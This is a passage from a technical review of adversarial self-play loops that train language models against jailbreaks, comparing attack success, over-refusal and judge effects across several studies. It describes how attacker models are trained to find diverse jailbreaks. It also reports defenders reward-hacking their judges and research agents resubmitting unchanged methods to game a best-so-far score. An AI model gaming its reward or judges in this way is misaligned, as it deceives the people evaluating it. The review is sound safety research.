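| Attacker without warm-up | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 28.2 | 79.6 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 | 77.0 |

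Full MAGIC has the highest attack success of the trained versions. Judged by that measure alone, the adaptive attacker made the defender worse.

But the other columns show that the defender trained on plain requests refuses half of the disguised harmless ones. It has mostly learned to refuse disguised prompts, whether or not they are harmful, and its discrimination is hardly better than the starting model's. Training on disguised prompts raises discrimination by 42 points. Letting the attacker learn then lowers it by 2 points, which is too small a change to mean much when the harmless test has only 250 prompts.

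Training the attacker does seem to protect usefulness. Full MAGIC's answer rate on plain harmless requests is 13 points higher than the frozen-attacker version's, and its AlpacaEval score is almost 10 points higher. This may be because MAGIC's attacker also earns reward when the defender refuses a harmless request. As the attacker learns to provoke such refusals, the defender practises avoiding them, whereas a frozen attacker can't learn to provoke them. Wen and colleagues claim that the full method balances safety and usefulness better, and their figures support that, but the figures don't show that adaptive attacks lowered attack success.

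The same correction helps Self-RedTeam, whose lead does not come simply from refusing more. With the added answers, the 14-billion-parameter model's discrimination is 59.7 after self-play and 48.3 after training on fixed prompts. For Llama, the values are 72.2 and 68.2. However, the fixed prompts contained no disguises, and MAGIC's results suggest that a good part of these leads may come from the disguises.

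### DPO inside a loop

AdvGame is the only one of the three loops that uses a DPO loss, so it is the most relevant to a comparison with offline DPO. At each step, the attacker takes one request and writes two disguised versions. The defender answers each version twice, and the judge picks the better answer to each, which produces two preference pairs for the defender. The judge then compares the two preferred answers to decide which version was the stronger attack, and the two versions become a preference pair for the attacker. Finally, both models take a DPO step.

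The attacker's winning version of a harmful request is the one that draws more compliance from the defender, and its winning version of a harmless request is the one that draws more of a refusal. Paulus and colleagues chose this rule over reversing the defender's preferences because that would also reward the attacker for making the defender write gibberish. The game is therefore not zero-sum, so Liu and colleagues' equilibrium theorem does not directly apply.

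Paulus and colleagues changed one part of the loop at a time and recorded attack success for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full AdvGame, online DPO | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Online IPO in place of DPO | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| DPO, judge scores each answer separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
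| GRPO, judge scores each answer separately | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| DPO, answers from the newest model only | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The fixed attacker in this test learned the required format but not how to write stronger attacks. Training against it still achieved 98% of the full method's reduction in attack success on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. Using a learning attacker instead roughly halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak, from 16.6% to 8.5%, which matters to a developer trying to eliminate the last ones. The comparison includes two general-ability scores, which barely differ, but no over-refusal rates. Given what happened in MAGIC, we can't assume the over-refusal rates were equal.

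The judge and the source of the answers made a bigger difference than the attacker. Attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8% when the judge scored answers separately instead of comparing two side by side. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score well without being better. When DPO also uses separate scores, it no longer clearly outperforms GRPO. Its attack success is lower than GRPO's on two of the three benchmarks and higher on the third. Much of online DPO's apparent advantage in AdvGame may therefore come from side-by-side judging. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning and a better reward might improve the GRPO version.

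The last row of the table doesn't fit easily with the usual argument for fresh data. In the full method, the training answers come from a moving average of the model's recent versions. Taking them from the newest version instead raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 49.5%. Lanchantin and colleagues found that slightly stale answers did little harm on mathematics and general instructions, but in this safety experiment they worked much better than the freshest ones. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the average smooths out sudden changes that destabilise training. If so, some staleness is useful, and a loop should not refresh its answers as fast as it can.

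IPO and DPO performed about equally well, so the choice of preference loss seems less important. Paulus and colleagues do not compare either method with training on a fixed set of pairs using the same loss.

### Attacks and judges from outside the loop

An attack that adapts to the finished model is a harder test than a list of ready-made prompts. AdvGame did best against such attacks. Against attacks that refine a readable prompt over repeated attempts, its Qwen defender's failure rate fell from 45–49% to 7–10%. Against machine-optimised text that people can't read, it fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. AdvGame's attacker never produces such text, so some of the defender's protection extends to kinds of attack it didn't train on.

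Multi-turn attacks were harder to defend against. In Wen and colleagues' test, the multi-turn attack X-Teaming got harmful content from the starting Qwen2.5-7B for 94.9% of the harmful goals and from the MAGIC version for 85.4%, counting an attack as successful if any of ten strategies worked. Individual strategies succeeded 50.7% of the time before training and 43.0% after. In Liu and colleagues' test, Self-RedTeam reduced attack success against Qwen2.5-7B from 88% to 80%.

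Wen and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attacker improved early on, but the defender adapted quickly, and the attacker then had more trouble finding successful attacks. They interpret the final stability as an approach to equilibrium. But X-Teaming still succeeded on most goals against the final defender, so the loop had stabilized while the model was still far from safe in conversation. Running the same game for longer might not have helped much, since the attacker had apparently run out of effective attacks of the kind it could write.

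The choice of judge can change these results considerably. MAGIC's training signal came from Qwen3Guard, which also scored most of the tests. On 320 plain HarmBench requests, Qwen3Guard flagged 80 unsafe answers from the starting model and 6 from the MAGIC version. In a separate test that appears to use the same requests, GPT-4o flagged 82 and 43. The gap between the judges is much larger after training, which could mean that the model learned to give unsafe answers that Qwen3Guard misses. That can't be the whole explanation, because Self-RedTeam's model, which trained with a different judge, shows a similar gap, with 15 unsafe answers according to Qwen3Guard and 62 according to GPT-4o.

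All three studies also ran PAIR, an attack that refines its prompt after each attempt, against the Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B. It succeeded 18.5% of the time in Liu and colleagues' test, 31.9% in Wen and colleagues', and 37.2% in Paulus and colleagues'. The studies may have tested different releases of the model, and their judges and settings differed. The 18.7-point gap between the lowest and highest results is larger than most of the gaps between adaptive and fixed training within any one study.

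In their main results, all three studies test the starting model and the fully trained model against these outside attacks. Wen and colleagues and Paulus and colleagues also test rival defences. None of these results covers the versions trained on fixed prompts or against a frozen attacker, so the hardest tests provide little evidence about what an adaptive attacker contributed.

### What each comparison holds equal

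In the baselines that best match their loops, the defender still generates new answers throughout training, so these baselines are not offline preference tuning. Saha and colleagues' baseline is offline, but it shares little with its loop except the training method. None of the four studies compares its loop with offline tuning at several budgets, so none can show whether the gap grows. In the table, "requests" means the plain prompts before an attacker rewrites them.

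| Comparison | Training method | Data volume | Computation | Answers in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues: loop and human-labelled pairs | same | 6 to 11 times less in the loop | not reported | fixed |
| Liu and colleagues: self-play and fixed prompts | same | same requests, 50% more training samples in self-play | 44% to 48% more time for self-play | fresh |
| Liu and colleagues: the same, with own answers added | same | same requests, more training samples in self-play | about equal time on Llama | fresh |
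| Paulus and colleagues: learning and fixed attacker | same | same requests | same limit on time and steps | fresh |
| Wen and colleagues: learning and frozen attacker | same | same requests | not reported | fresh |
| Paulus and colleagues: AdvGame and Self-RedTeam | different | different | up to 768 processor-hours for AdvGame, about 8 to 16 for Self-RedTeam | fresh |

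## Safety measured after each round

Some studies test a loop's defender after every round on a fixed set of attacks. Saha and colleagues report scores for each stage, and exact figures are available for two older loops, MART and SEAS. These scores cover only the loop, so they can show whether its safety plateaus but not whether its lead over offline preference tuning shrinks.

### MART: four rounds of imitation

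The first safety loops relied on people. Anthropic's work on a helpful and harmless assistant (Bai and colleagues, 2022) and Meta's Llama 2 (2023) both repeatedly updated preference training with new human feedback. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic collected 42,000 hostile prompts from more than 100 crowdworkers, and that Meta collected 14 batches from more than 350 people over several months.

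MART uses a language model instead of people to write hostile prompts. Ge and colleagues started with a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model without specific safety training as both attacker and defender, and gave the attacker about 1,700 hand-written hostile prompts to begin with. In each round, the attacker was given prompts that had worked before and wrote similar ones. Two reward models then scored the defender's answers for safety and helpfulness. The attacker trained on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, and the defender trained on its own answers that scored well on both measures. Unlike DPO, this method does not use the bad answers to train the defender.

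The table shows the percentage of test prompts that received an unsafe answer, as scored by the safety reward model. The brackets show the fall since the previous round, first in percentage points and then as a share of the previous round's failures.

| Test prompts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the project | 31.38 | 15.43 (16.0; 51%) | 10.11 (5.3; 34%) | 5.85 (4.3; 42%) | 4.79 (1.1; 18%) |
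| Anthropic's hostile prompts | 26.73 | 15.05 (11.7; 44%) | 9.99 (5.1; 34%) | 7.31 (2.7; 27%) | 6.92 (0.4; 5%) |

With failures this rare, the share of remaining failures that a round fixes is the better guide to whether it works as well as earlier rounds. On Anthropic's prompts, that share falls every round. On the project's own prompts, it does not fall until the fourth round. That round fixed a net 8 of the project's 752 prompts and a net 9 of Anthropic's 2,312. Both changes are smaller than one standard error if we treat the rounds as independent samples, so the last round may have brought no real gain.

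The attacker's success rate against the current defender was 29.7% in the first round and 31.9% in the second, then fell to 20.3% and 10.2%. The loop stopped there because Ge and colleagues found it hard to collect enough successful attacks to train a fifth round. They suggest that people or other attack methods would have to supply new attacks for safety to improve further. The levelling-off therefore reflects the limits of this attacker as much as those of the defender. The training method also varied slightly between rounds. The first round added answers that the defender wrote when given a safety instruction, and the last sampled several answers to each prompt because too few good ones were left.

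Human annotators rated only the starting model and the final one. On the project's prompts, they found that unsafe answers fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a cut of about half, while the reward model measured a cut of 85%. The same reward model had selected the training data, so the defender may have learned to produce answers that it rates too favorably. But the reward model also flagged only 2.9% of answers from ChatGPT and 2.7% from GPT-4, neither of which had trained in this loop, while annotators flagged 5.7% and 5.6%. It therefore seems to exaggerate the difference between safe and unsafe models in general. The true curve is probably flatter than the one in the table, but we can't tell where its slope changes without human ratings for the rounds in between.

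Helpfulness on the project's ordinary questions was 3% to 4% lower after the fourth round than after the first, and it barely changed on AlpacaEval. Neither set is designed to detect over-refusal.

### SEAS: three rounds of DPO

In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained both the attacker and the defender with DPO, which makes their loop closer to offline preference tuning. The defender began as a Llama-3-8B model trained to follow instructions but with no additional safety training. In each round, the attacker wrote five attacks for each of 5,000 seed prompts, the defender answered every attack five times, and a safety classifier labelled all 125,000 answers. The defender then trained on 2,000 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same attack. To protect the defender's general ability, Diao and colleagues added 7,000 general pairs in the first round and 14,000 in each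 later one. The DPO reference model in each round was the defender from the previous round.

The attack success rates below use the same format as the MART table.

| Test prompts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the project | 62.20 | 21.35 (40.9; 66%) | 10.95 (10.4; 49%) | 7.00 (4.0; 36%) |
| Beaver | 24.86 | 7.14 (17.7; 71%) | 6.14 (1.0; 14%) | 5.14 (1.0; 16%) |
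| Anthropic's hh-rlhf | 20.36 | 3.80 (16.6; 81%) | 3.20 (0.6; 16%) | 2.50 (0.7; 22%) |

On the two public sets, at least 90% of the total improvement came in the first round, and the second and third rounds brought small gains of about equal size. On the project's own prompts, which resemble the training attacks, the gains lasted longer.

The round that brings the most improvement also depends on the training method. Diao and colleagues ran a version of MART for two rounds, and its score on their own prompts was 67.9% after the first and 32.9% after the second (lower is safer). Almost all of its measured progress came in round two, whereas SEAS made most of its progress in round one. This version of MART shows the attacker three example prompts instead of one, and Ge and colleagues had found it weaker than their main method.

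Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's own safety-trained version of the same base model, scored 5.5%, 2.0% and 1.6% on the three sets, making it safer on each than the SEAS defender after three rounds. Diao and colleagues attribute this to extensive manual red-teaming. The budgets differ greatly, but the result shows that a very unsafe model can improve quickly and still end up less safe than one trained through an ordinary production process.

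SEAS also includes a test that most loops lack, in which every attacker faces every defender. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Attacker | Starting defender | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting attacker | 54.9 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| After round 1 | 88.2 | 59.0 | 14.6 | 7.1 |
| After round 2 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 51.5 | 24.9 |
| After round 3 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 92.9 | 74.0 |

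The final defender has a failure rate of 3.1% against the starting attacker and 74% against the newest one. It had not yet trained on the newest attacker's prompts, so the higher rate doesn't show that training had stopped working. A fourth round would have had plenty of successful attacks to learn from, whereas MART's attacker was running out of them.

The table also shows that the first round cut the success rate of the attacks it trained on from 54.9% to 16.4%, a 70% reduction. The second round achieved a 75% reduction, from 59.0% to 14.6%, but the third achieved only 52%, from 51.5% to 24.9%. The amount of general data can't explain the third round's smaller reduction, because the second and third rounds used the same mixture. The attacks may have become harder to train away. The slowdown doesn't appear on the public test sets, where the third round did as well as the second.

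### ReSI: a new recipe each round

In the ReSI loop, Zheng and colleagues search for a new training recipe each round, which tests whether a loop that has slowed down needs a different recipe.

At the start of each round, three attack programs each try all the training requests from WildJailbreak. DARWIN evolves a pool of strategies, JailbreakSkill improves reusable strategies by analysing its failures, and the third program is the attacker from MAGIC. GPT-4o scores the answers from 1 to 5, and an attack counts as a success only if the answer scores 5, meaning full compliance.

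Pilot trials then combine each attack source with each of three training methods:

- supervised training on critiques of the model's own answers, so that it learns to recognise a violation;
- supervised training on harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, with a suitable answer to each;
- reinforcement learning that rewards safe answers to harmful requests and safe, complete answers to harmless ones.

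By default, a pilot uses 512 successful attacks and stops after 128 supervised updates or 8 iterations of reinforcement learning. One promising but weak combination can get a second trial with up to 2,048 attacks. The two combinations with the largest safety gains are then fully trained on all the successful attacks from their source.

If a fully trained model falls short, GPT-4o, acting as a research agent, chooses a revision. It can add a second attack source if safety has barely improved, extra harmless examples that resemble harmful ones if the model refuses too much, or more general data if instruction-following has suffered. Each training phase allows three revisions, and a supervised model can continue into reinforcement learning.

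Finally, a candidate $M'$ has to pass a gate with three conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ASR}(M_t) - \text{ASR}(M') &> 0\\
\text{BC}(M') &\ge \text{BC}(M_0) - 0.03\\
\text{IF}(M') &\ge \text{IF}(M_0) - 0.03
\end{aligned}
$$

ASR is the attack success rate on a validation set, BC is the share of harmless requests that the model answers in full, and IF is the share of instructions it follows. $M_t$ is the current model and $M_0$ is the original. The permitted loss of three percentage points is measured against $M_0$ so that small losses don't add up over many rounds.

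The table shows each model's results, in percent, before and after ReSI. H-CoT is an attack on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

| Model | Accepted rounds | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | H-CoT | X-Teaming | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.05 → 0.45 | 3.75 → 0.00 | 72 → 4 | 80.50 → 16.98 | 96.0 → 98.8 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 85.15 → 2.60 | 53.50 → 3.00 | 98 → 18 | 100.00 → 27.67 | 96.0 → 93.2 |
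| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.15 → 0.70 | 33.25 → 2.00 | 100 → 0 | 98.74 → 37.74 | 96.4 → 98.4 |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.10 → 0.35 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 82 → 6 | 64.78 → 43.40 | 88.4 → 85.6 |

The X-Teaming results are the most impressive. No model trained on this attack, yet its mean success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. The attack succeeded 56.69% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, the best of four frontier models in the same test. The H-CoT results are weaker evidence of generalisation, because Zheng and colleagues used H-CoT requests to choose between candidates. All the safety scores also depend on one judge and a lenient threshold. The judge's instructions define a 4 as an answer that contains explicitly prohibited content, but only a 5 counts as a failure, so a model whose answers moved from 5s to 4s would look much safer than it was.

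The models mostly kept their general ability, except Ministral, which lost 5 points on a graduate-level science test and 3 on a broad knowledge test, neither of which the gate checks.

### How much the later rounds contributed

Zheng and colleagues publish no benchmark scores for the models between rounds, so each round's contribution has to be inferred from indirect evidence. Safin is a useful case because it had only one accepted round. Its training recipe used prompts from the original WildJailbreak set and none from the three attack programs. The 21-point fall on X-Teaming therefore came from a process that was barely a loop, a single supervised run on existing prompts.

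ReSI can also be compared with MAGIC and A3, two methods it draws on. A3 is an automated search that builds and tunes one supervised training set. The figures are X-Teaming success rates in percent.

| Model | A3 alone | MAGIC alone | ReSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 64.15 | 16.98 | 16.98 |
| Ministral | 95.60 | 78.62 | 27.67 |
| DeepSeek | 57.23 | 97.48 | 37.74 |
| Safin | 58.49 | not tested | 43.40 |

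On Qwen, MAGIC alone scored exactly the same on safety as two rounds of ReSI, but it answered fewer harmless requests (92.0% against 98.8%). On DeepSeek, MAGIC barely improved safety, and A3 worked much better. Choosing the right method for each model clearly matters, and part of ReSI's lead may come from that choice rather than from repeating rounds.

The number of training examples also fell sharply between rounds for Ministral and Qwen. Ministral used 21,681 examples over the two stages of its first round and 1,088 in its second. Qwen used 20,823 in its first round and 6,070 in its second. Only DeepSeek used the same number in each round, 8,400. If safety is plotted by round, Ministral's curve could flatten simply because its second round used about a twentieth as many examples as its first.

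### What stopped the loop

According to Zheng and colleagues, all four loops ended because no candidate in the next round passed the gate. They do not report which condition the last candidates failed. The reason DeepSeek's loop ended is also unclear, because it had three accepted rounds, the default maximum, and a fourth could have been run and rejected only under a higher limit.

The gate's tests are small. It normally measures safety on 128 WildJailbreak requests held back from the data pool that supplied the training requests. A model that fails on 0.45% of such requests, as the final Qwen model did, has about a 56% chance of showing no failures among 128. To account for this, the default settings change the test when the current model fails on fewer than 5% of these requests. The gate then measures the safety gain on 50 H-CoT requests and allows the WildJailbreak failure rate to rise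 by at most two percentage points.

The second measure also had little room left to show improvement. In the selection tests, Qwen's second accepted model failed on none of the WildJailbreak requests and 2 of the 50 H-CoT requests, so the next candidate could improve by at most two requests. DeepSeek's final model failed on none of the 50 H-CoT requests in the published test, which overlaps with the gate's. If the gate's test gave the same result, the gate would have rejected any further update, even one that halved DeepSeek's failures under X-Teaming, because no candidate can improve on zero failures. At that point, 27 of 159 X-Teaming goals still succeeded against Qwen and 60 of 159 against DeepSeek, so the measure probably reached its limit for these two models before their weaknesses were fixed.

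This explanation fits the other two models less well. Ministral still failed on 9 of the 50 H-CoT requests and Safin on 3, so a safer candidate could still have scored better. However, the share of harmless requests that each model answered had fallen by 2.8 points from its original level, close to the permitted loss of 3. The gate tests this on only 50 requests, so one extra refusal lowers the share by 2 points and two exceed the limit. Over-refusal could therefore have blocked further updates to both models. The search may also have run out of options, because the attack programs always started from the same pool of requests and only three training methods were available.

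Qwen's second round illustrates how noisy the decisions were. The best pilot had an H-CoT failure rate of 16%. Full supervised training on four times as many examples raised it to 26% and reduced instruction-following too much. Reinforcement learning from that rejected model lowered the rate to 4% after 20 steps, but it was back at 8% after 50. The test had 50 requests, so the difference between 4% and 8% is two answers. Zheng and colleagues say that their single-run comparisons don't establish statistical significance. Picking the best of several checkpoints on such a small test also tends to favor one that scored well by chance.

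### Searching longer for a better recipe

If a loop stops because it has too few training methods to choose from, a wider search should take it further. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents invent the methods. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one problem at a time, such as jailbreaks, prompt injection or deception. Each agent had up to 48 hours to read the literature, write a training program, train the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, check the scores and try again. Every program started from the original target model, so the iterations improved the training method, but no model went through repeated rounds of training.

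The agents improved safety on all ten problems, and the best-scoring method for each also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. On average, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. The score at each point is the best result so far, so it can never fall, and a lucky result can raise it. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting unchanged methods in the hope of a higher score, which accounted for 26 of the 1,601 methods.

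Two longer runs come closer to showing whether the search levels off. Twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger models, trying to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. Petri, an automated auditor, held 548 adversarial conversations with each trained model. The score, out of 100, combines how many behaviours improved with how much of the possible improvement each one achieved.

| Time | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
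|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.19 | 4.18 |
| End of day 1 | 17.13 | 20.19 |
| Day 3 | 18.25 | 38.66 |
| Day 7 | 21.61 | 38.66 |

After a day the two runs looked similar. Over the next two days, the Qwen run's score nearly doubled while the GLM run's hardly changed. The Qwen run then produced 112 more submissions in 80 hours without any improvement, whereas the best method in the GLM run came 15 hours before the end. A forecast based on the first day, or on the first three, would have been wrong about at least one of the runs.

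Unlike Zheng and colleagues, Chen and colleagues report why they rejected submissions. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections in the GLM run and 84 of the 90 in the Qwen run. The highest-scoring GLM submission reached 48.02, more than twice the winner's score, but it refused too many harmless requests. In both runs, safety levelled off only among submissions that kept usefulness unchanged, so a developer who accepted more refusals could have had a safer model. This makes it more plausible that over-refusal ended the Ministral and Safin loops, although the systems differ in almost everything else.

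The available training methods also affected the results. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes, agents limited to ordinary supervised training closed 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score when they could construct any data. They closed 18.7% when they could also train the model to stay close to a frozen copy of itself, and 26.4% with no restrictions. Each figure comes from one run on a single small model. Still, a search that appears finished with one set of methods can improve further with another, and ReSI's search had only three methods.

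Better benchmark scores did not always mean a safer model. For two problems, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from different points in the ranking, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the ranking 2.5 and the best method 2.1. For deception, the scores were 7.5, 5.4 and 5.7. The middle-ranked methods had already achieved nearly all the improvement. Chen and colleagues caution that they audited too few methods to distinguish a plateau from slow, steady progress. Training toward the benchmarks may have stopped making the models safer, or models this small may have been close to their limit.

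A search aimed at a single test did much worse on other tests. Agents that optimised for one prompt-injection benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on it but only 2.0% on a second, and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). ReSI's gate also relied on only one or two safety tests, yet its gains carried over to X-Teaming. One likely reason is that ReSI compared a limited number of training recipes and trained on thousands of varied attacks, which made overfitting to the gate's tests harder.

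Recipe search can improve offline tuning too, which complicates the case for loops. Many of the agents' methods used preference optimisation such as DPO, and each trained the original model only once. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 training sets on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data. After training on it, the model scored 65% on Petri alignment, compared with 72% for the released version. A fair test of ReSI would therefore apply the same search over methods and data to an offline baseline, then measure how much of the loop's lead remained.

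## Causes of slowing: repetitive attacks, lost defences and exploited judges

MART's loop ended when its attacker could no longer produce enough successful attacks for another round. Other loops keep running and producing data, but the defender learns less from it. The attacker may be repeating a few kinds of attack, or new training may be erasing old defences. The defender may also have learned to score well with the judge without becoming safer.

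### Attackers that repeat themselves

An attacker earns reward for every attack that works. Once one pattern works on many requests, training mostly reinforces that pattern. *DACE* calls the result strategy collapse. To measure it, the paper sorts attacks into a grid of 12 categories of risk, such as violent crime or privacy, and 10 styles of disguise, such as role play or technical jargon. If $p_b$ is the share of attacks in cell $b$, the measure is the normalised entropy

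$$\frac{H(p)}{\ln 120} = -\frac{1}{\ln 120}\sum_{b=1}^{120} p_b \ln p_b$$

It equals 1 when the attacks are spread evenly over all 120 cells and 0 when they all fall in one. Attacks spread evenly over 6 cells score ln 6 / ln 120, or about 0.37.

Coverage, the share of cells that contain at least one attack, is a simpler measure than entropy, but a high score is easier to reach. Suppose an attacker has 4,000 successful attacks, with one in each of 114 cells and the rest spread evenly over the other six. Its coverage is 100%, but its entropy is only 0.42.

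In the last 15 steps of training, MAGIC's attacker covered 46% of the grid and DACE's covered 88%, but their entropies were nearly the same, at 0.71 and 0.72. DACE's attacker reached many more cells but spread its attacks only slightly more evenly. MAGIC's attacker doesn't name its strategies, so a classifier sorted its attacks into cells afterwards. The paper says it applied the same procedure to both methods, and that leaving out attacks that fitted no cell would, if anything, understate DACE's lead.

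Testing the attackers on models they never trained against gives better evidence. *DACE* had each attacker rewrite 600 plain harmful requests and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Attacker | Average over four unseen models | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.9 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.3 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
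| DACE, step 150 | 63.5 | 15.0 | 4.5 |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.7 | 16.3 | 5.3 |

By step 300, MAGIC's attacker was weaker than the original untrained model, even against its own defender. Switching back to the original model at that point would have exposed more failures. DACE's attacker kept improving against unseen models, although these are single runs.

However, the untrained attacker also succeeded about twice as often against DACE's defender as DACE's own attacker did. The paper takes the low success rate of DACE's attacker as a sign of a strong defender. It could equally mean that the defender has adapted to the way that attacker writes prompts and is less prepared for prompts written in other ways.

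A high attack success rate can be a symptom of collapse, where the attacker repeats nearly the same prompt. Tan and colleagues trained attackers with and without a defender that changed during training, and with and without a penalty for repetition. The diversity score compares the wording and meaning of the prompts, and a value near zero means they are almost identical.

| Attacker training | Diversity | Success against Nemotron-Nano-8B | Success against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
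|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop, with penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Full loop, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Attacker alone, with penalty | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker alone, no penalty | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The last attacker repeated a fixed template that nearly always worked on the weaker model and almost never on the stronger one. Training the attacker inside the loop increased diversity far more than the penalty did. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone, its prompts for 1,000 different requests also converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, but they stayed varied under self-play. A likely reason is that the defender learns to resist any pattern the attacker overuses.

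*Be Your Own Red Teamer* concludes that training the attacker and defender together is enough to keep attacks diverse. Its method, Safety Self-Play (SSP), has no diversity reward, yet the SSP attacker scored 0.95 to 0.97 for diversity, about the same as an attacker trained specifically to be diverse. But that score measures overlap in wording, so an attacker could score well by rephrasing one trick many times. MAGIC's attacker still declined, even though it also trained against a defender that was learning.

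### Rewarding unexplored attacks

Tan and colleagues' penalty deducts more reward the more a new successful prompt resembles earlier ones. They also train the attacker against several defenders at once, as GPT-Red does. After four iterations, this attacker did better against all three test models than one trained against a single defender.

DACE rewards new strategies instead of new wording. The attacker has to name a risk category and a style along with each prompt it writes, and an archive stores the attacks that succeed. The coverage reward for attack $x$ is

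$$R_{\text{div}}(x)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{H(\mathcal A\cup\{x\})-H(\mathcal A)}{\max_b\,[H(\mathcal A\cup\{x_b\})-H(\mathcal A)]}\right)$$

where $H(\mathcal A)$ is the entropy of the archive and $x_b$ is an imagined attack in cell $b$. The numerator is the entropy that the new attack adds, and the denominator is the most that any single attack could add.

In a grid of three cells, an archive of ten attacks might have seven in one cell, three in another and none in the last. A new attack in the empty cell would earn the full reward of 1, one in the cell with three attacks would earn 0.18, and one in the fullest cell would earn nothing. Without the denominator, the reward would fade as the archive grew, because one more attack barely changes the entropy of an archive of 4,000. An attack that fails gets half the coverage reward, so the attacker still has some incentive to try cells where nothing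 has worked yet.

The attacker could cheat by naming an empty cell but writing its usual attack. To check for this, *DACE* used a separate classifier to relabel 4,000 prompts at each of three points in training. The classifier plays no part in training, so the attacker can't learn to fool it. Its labels matched the attacker's on both category and style 94% to 96% of the time, with no steady decline, and the mismatched prompts had not earned extra reward.

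Without the coverage reward, the archive has 35% coverage and an entropy of 0.52 after 300 steps, compared with 100% and 0.90 for the full method. Entropy was already 0.53 at step 100, so the attacker narrowed early and never recovered. The category grid doesn't explain the difference, because giving it to MAGIC's attacker without the reward lowered attack success on WildJailbreak only from 19.8% to 19.3%.

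The wider range of attacks also helped against much stronger models. When used once per request, DACE's attacker succeeded 1.9 percentage points more often than an untrained one against both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Its lead grew to between 4 and 11 points when it was used inside four automated search programs. An attacker that had memorised a single trick would probably not have widened its lead, since the search programs could find one good phrasing by themselves.

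### Old attacks that work again

A defender that trains only on the newest attacks can lose its protection against earlier ones. *DACE* calls this adversarial forgetting and defines it as

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb E_{x\in\mathcal H_{t_0}}\big[\text{ASR}_t(x)-\text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal H_{t_0}$ is the set of attacks that succeeded at step $t_0$, and $\text{ASR}_t(x)$ is the probability that attack $x$ works on the defender at the later step $t$. The defender has forgotten if $F$ exceeds a small tolerance.

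This statistic misses the most likely kind of forgetting. Suppose some attacks succeed 80% of the time when the attacker finds them. Training cuts this to 10%, but after later rounds it climbs back to 40%. $F$ is then 40 − 80 = −40 points, which indicates no forgetting, although the defender has lost 30 points of protection. The baseline is high because the set contains only attacks that had just worked, so it measures the defender at its weakest against them. $F$ is positive only if the defender ends up worse against these attacks than it was before it first saw them.

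Comparing the final defender with the best intermediate one solves the problem. If $\bar A_s$ is the average success rate of the same attacks against the defender at step $s$, the loss is

$$L(t_0,t)=\bar A_t-\min_{t_0\le s\le t}\bar A_s$$

which gives 40 − 10 = 30 points in the example. Developers would need to save the intermediate defenders. They would also need to test the best one again on fresh answers, because the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be too low.

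The published results for DACE include neither quantity. They give the success rate of 4,000 attacks from an earlier point in training against the final defender of the same run. Without the replay pool, a store of old attacks for retraining, the rate was 24.5% for attacks archived around step 100 and 12.8% for those from around step 300. With the pool, the rates were 7.3% and 8.1%. Forgetting would make old attacks work better than recent ones, as they did without the pool, but without measurements from intermediate defenders we can't tell whether the defender ever resisted the old attacks better. The full method's rates are also low partly because its defender trained on attacks from the same archive used to test it. New attacks of the same kinds as the old ones would be a fairer test.

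Forgetting may also take more rounds to appear than many loops run. SEAS uses no replay, yet its starting attacker's success rate fell in every round, from 54.9% to 3.1%.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* infers forgetting from the training rewards. Without a replay pool, the attacker's and defender's rewards mirrored each other and oscillated around 0.5. But the two rewards for each exchange always add up to 1, so they must mirror each other, and they would also stay near 0.5 if both sides improved at the same pace. With the pool, both rewards rose overall. They can't both rise on the same exchanges, so the increase must come partly from combining different sets of fresh and replayed exchanges.

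### Replaying the hardest attacks

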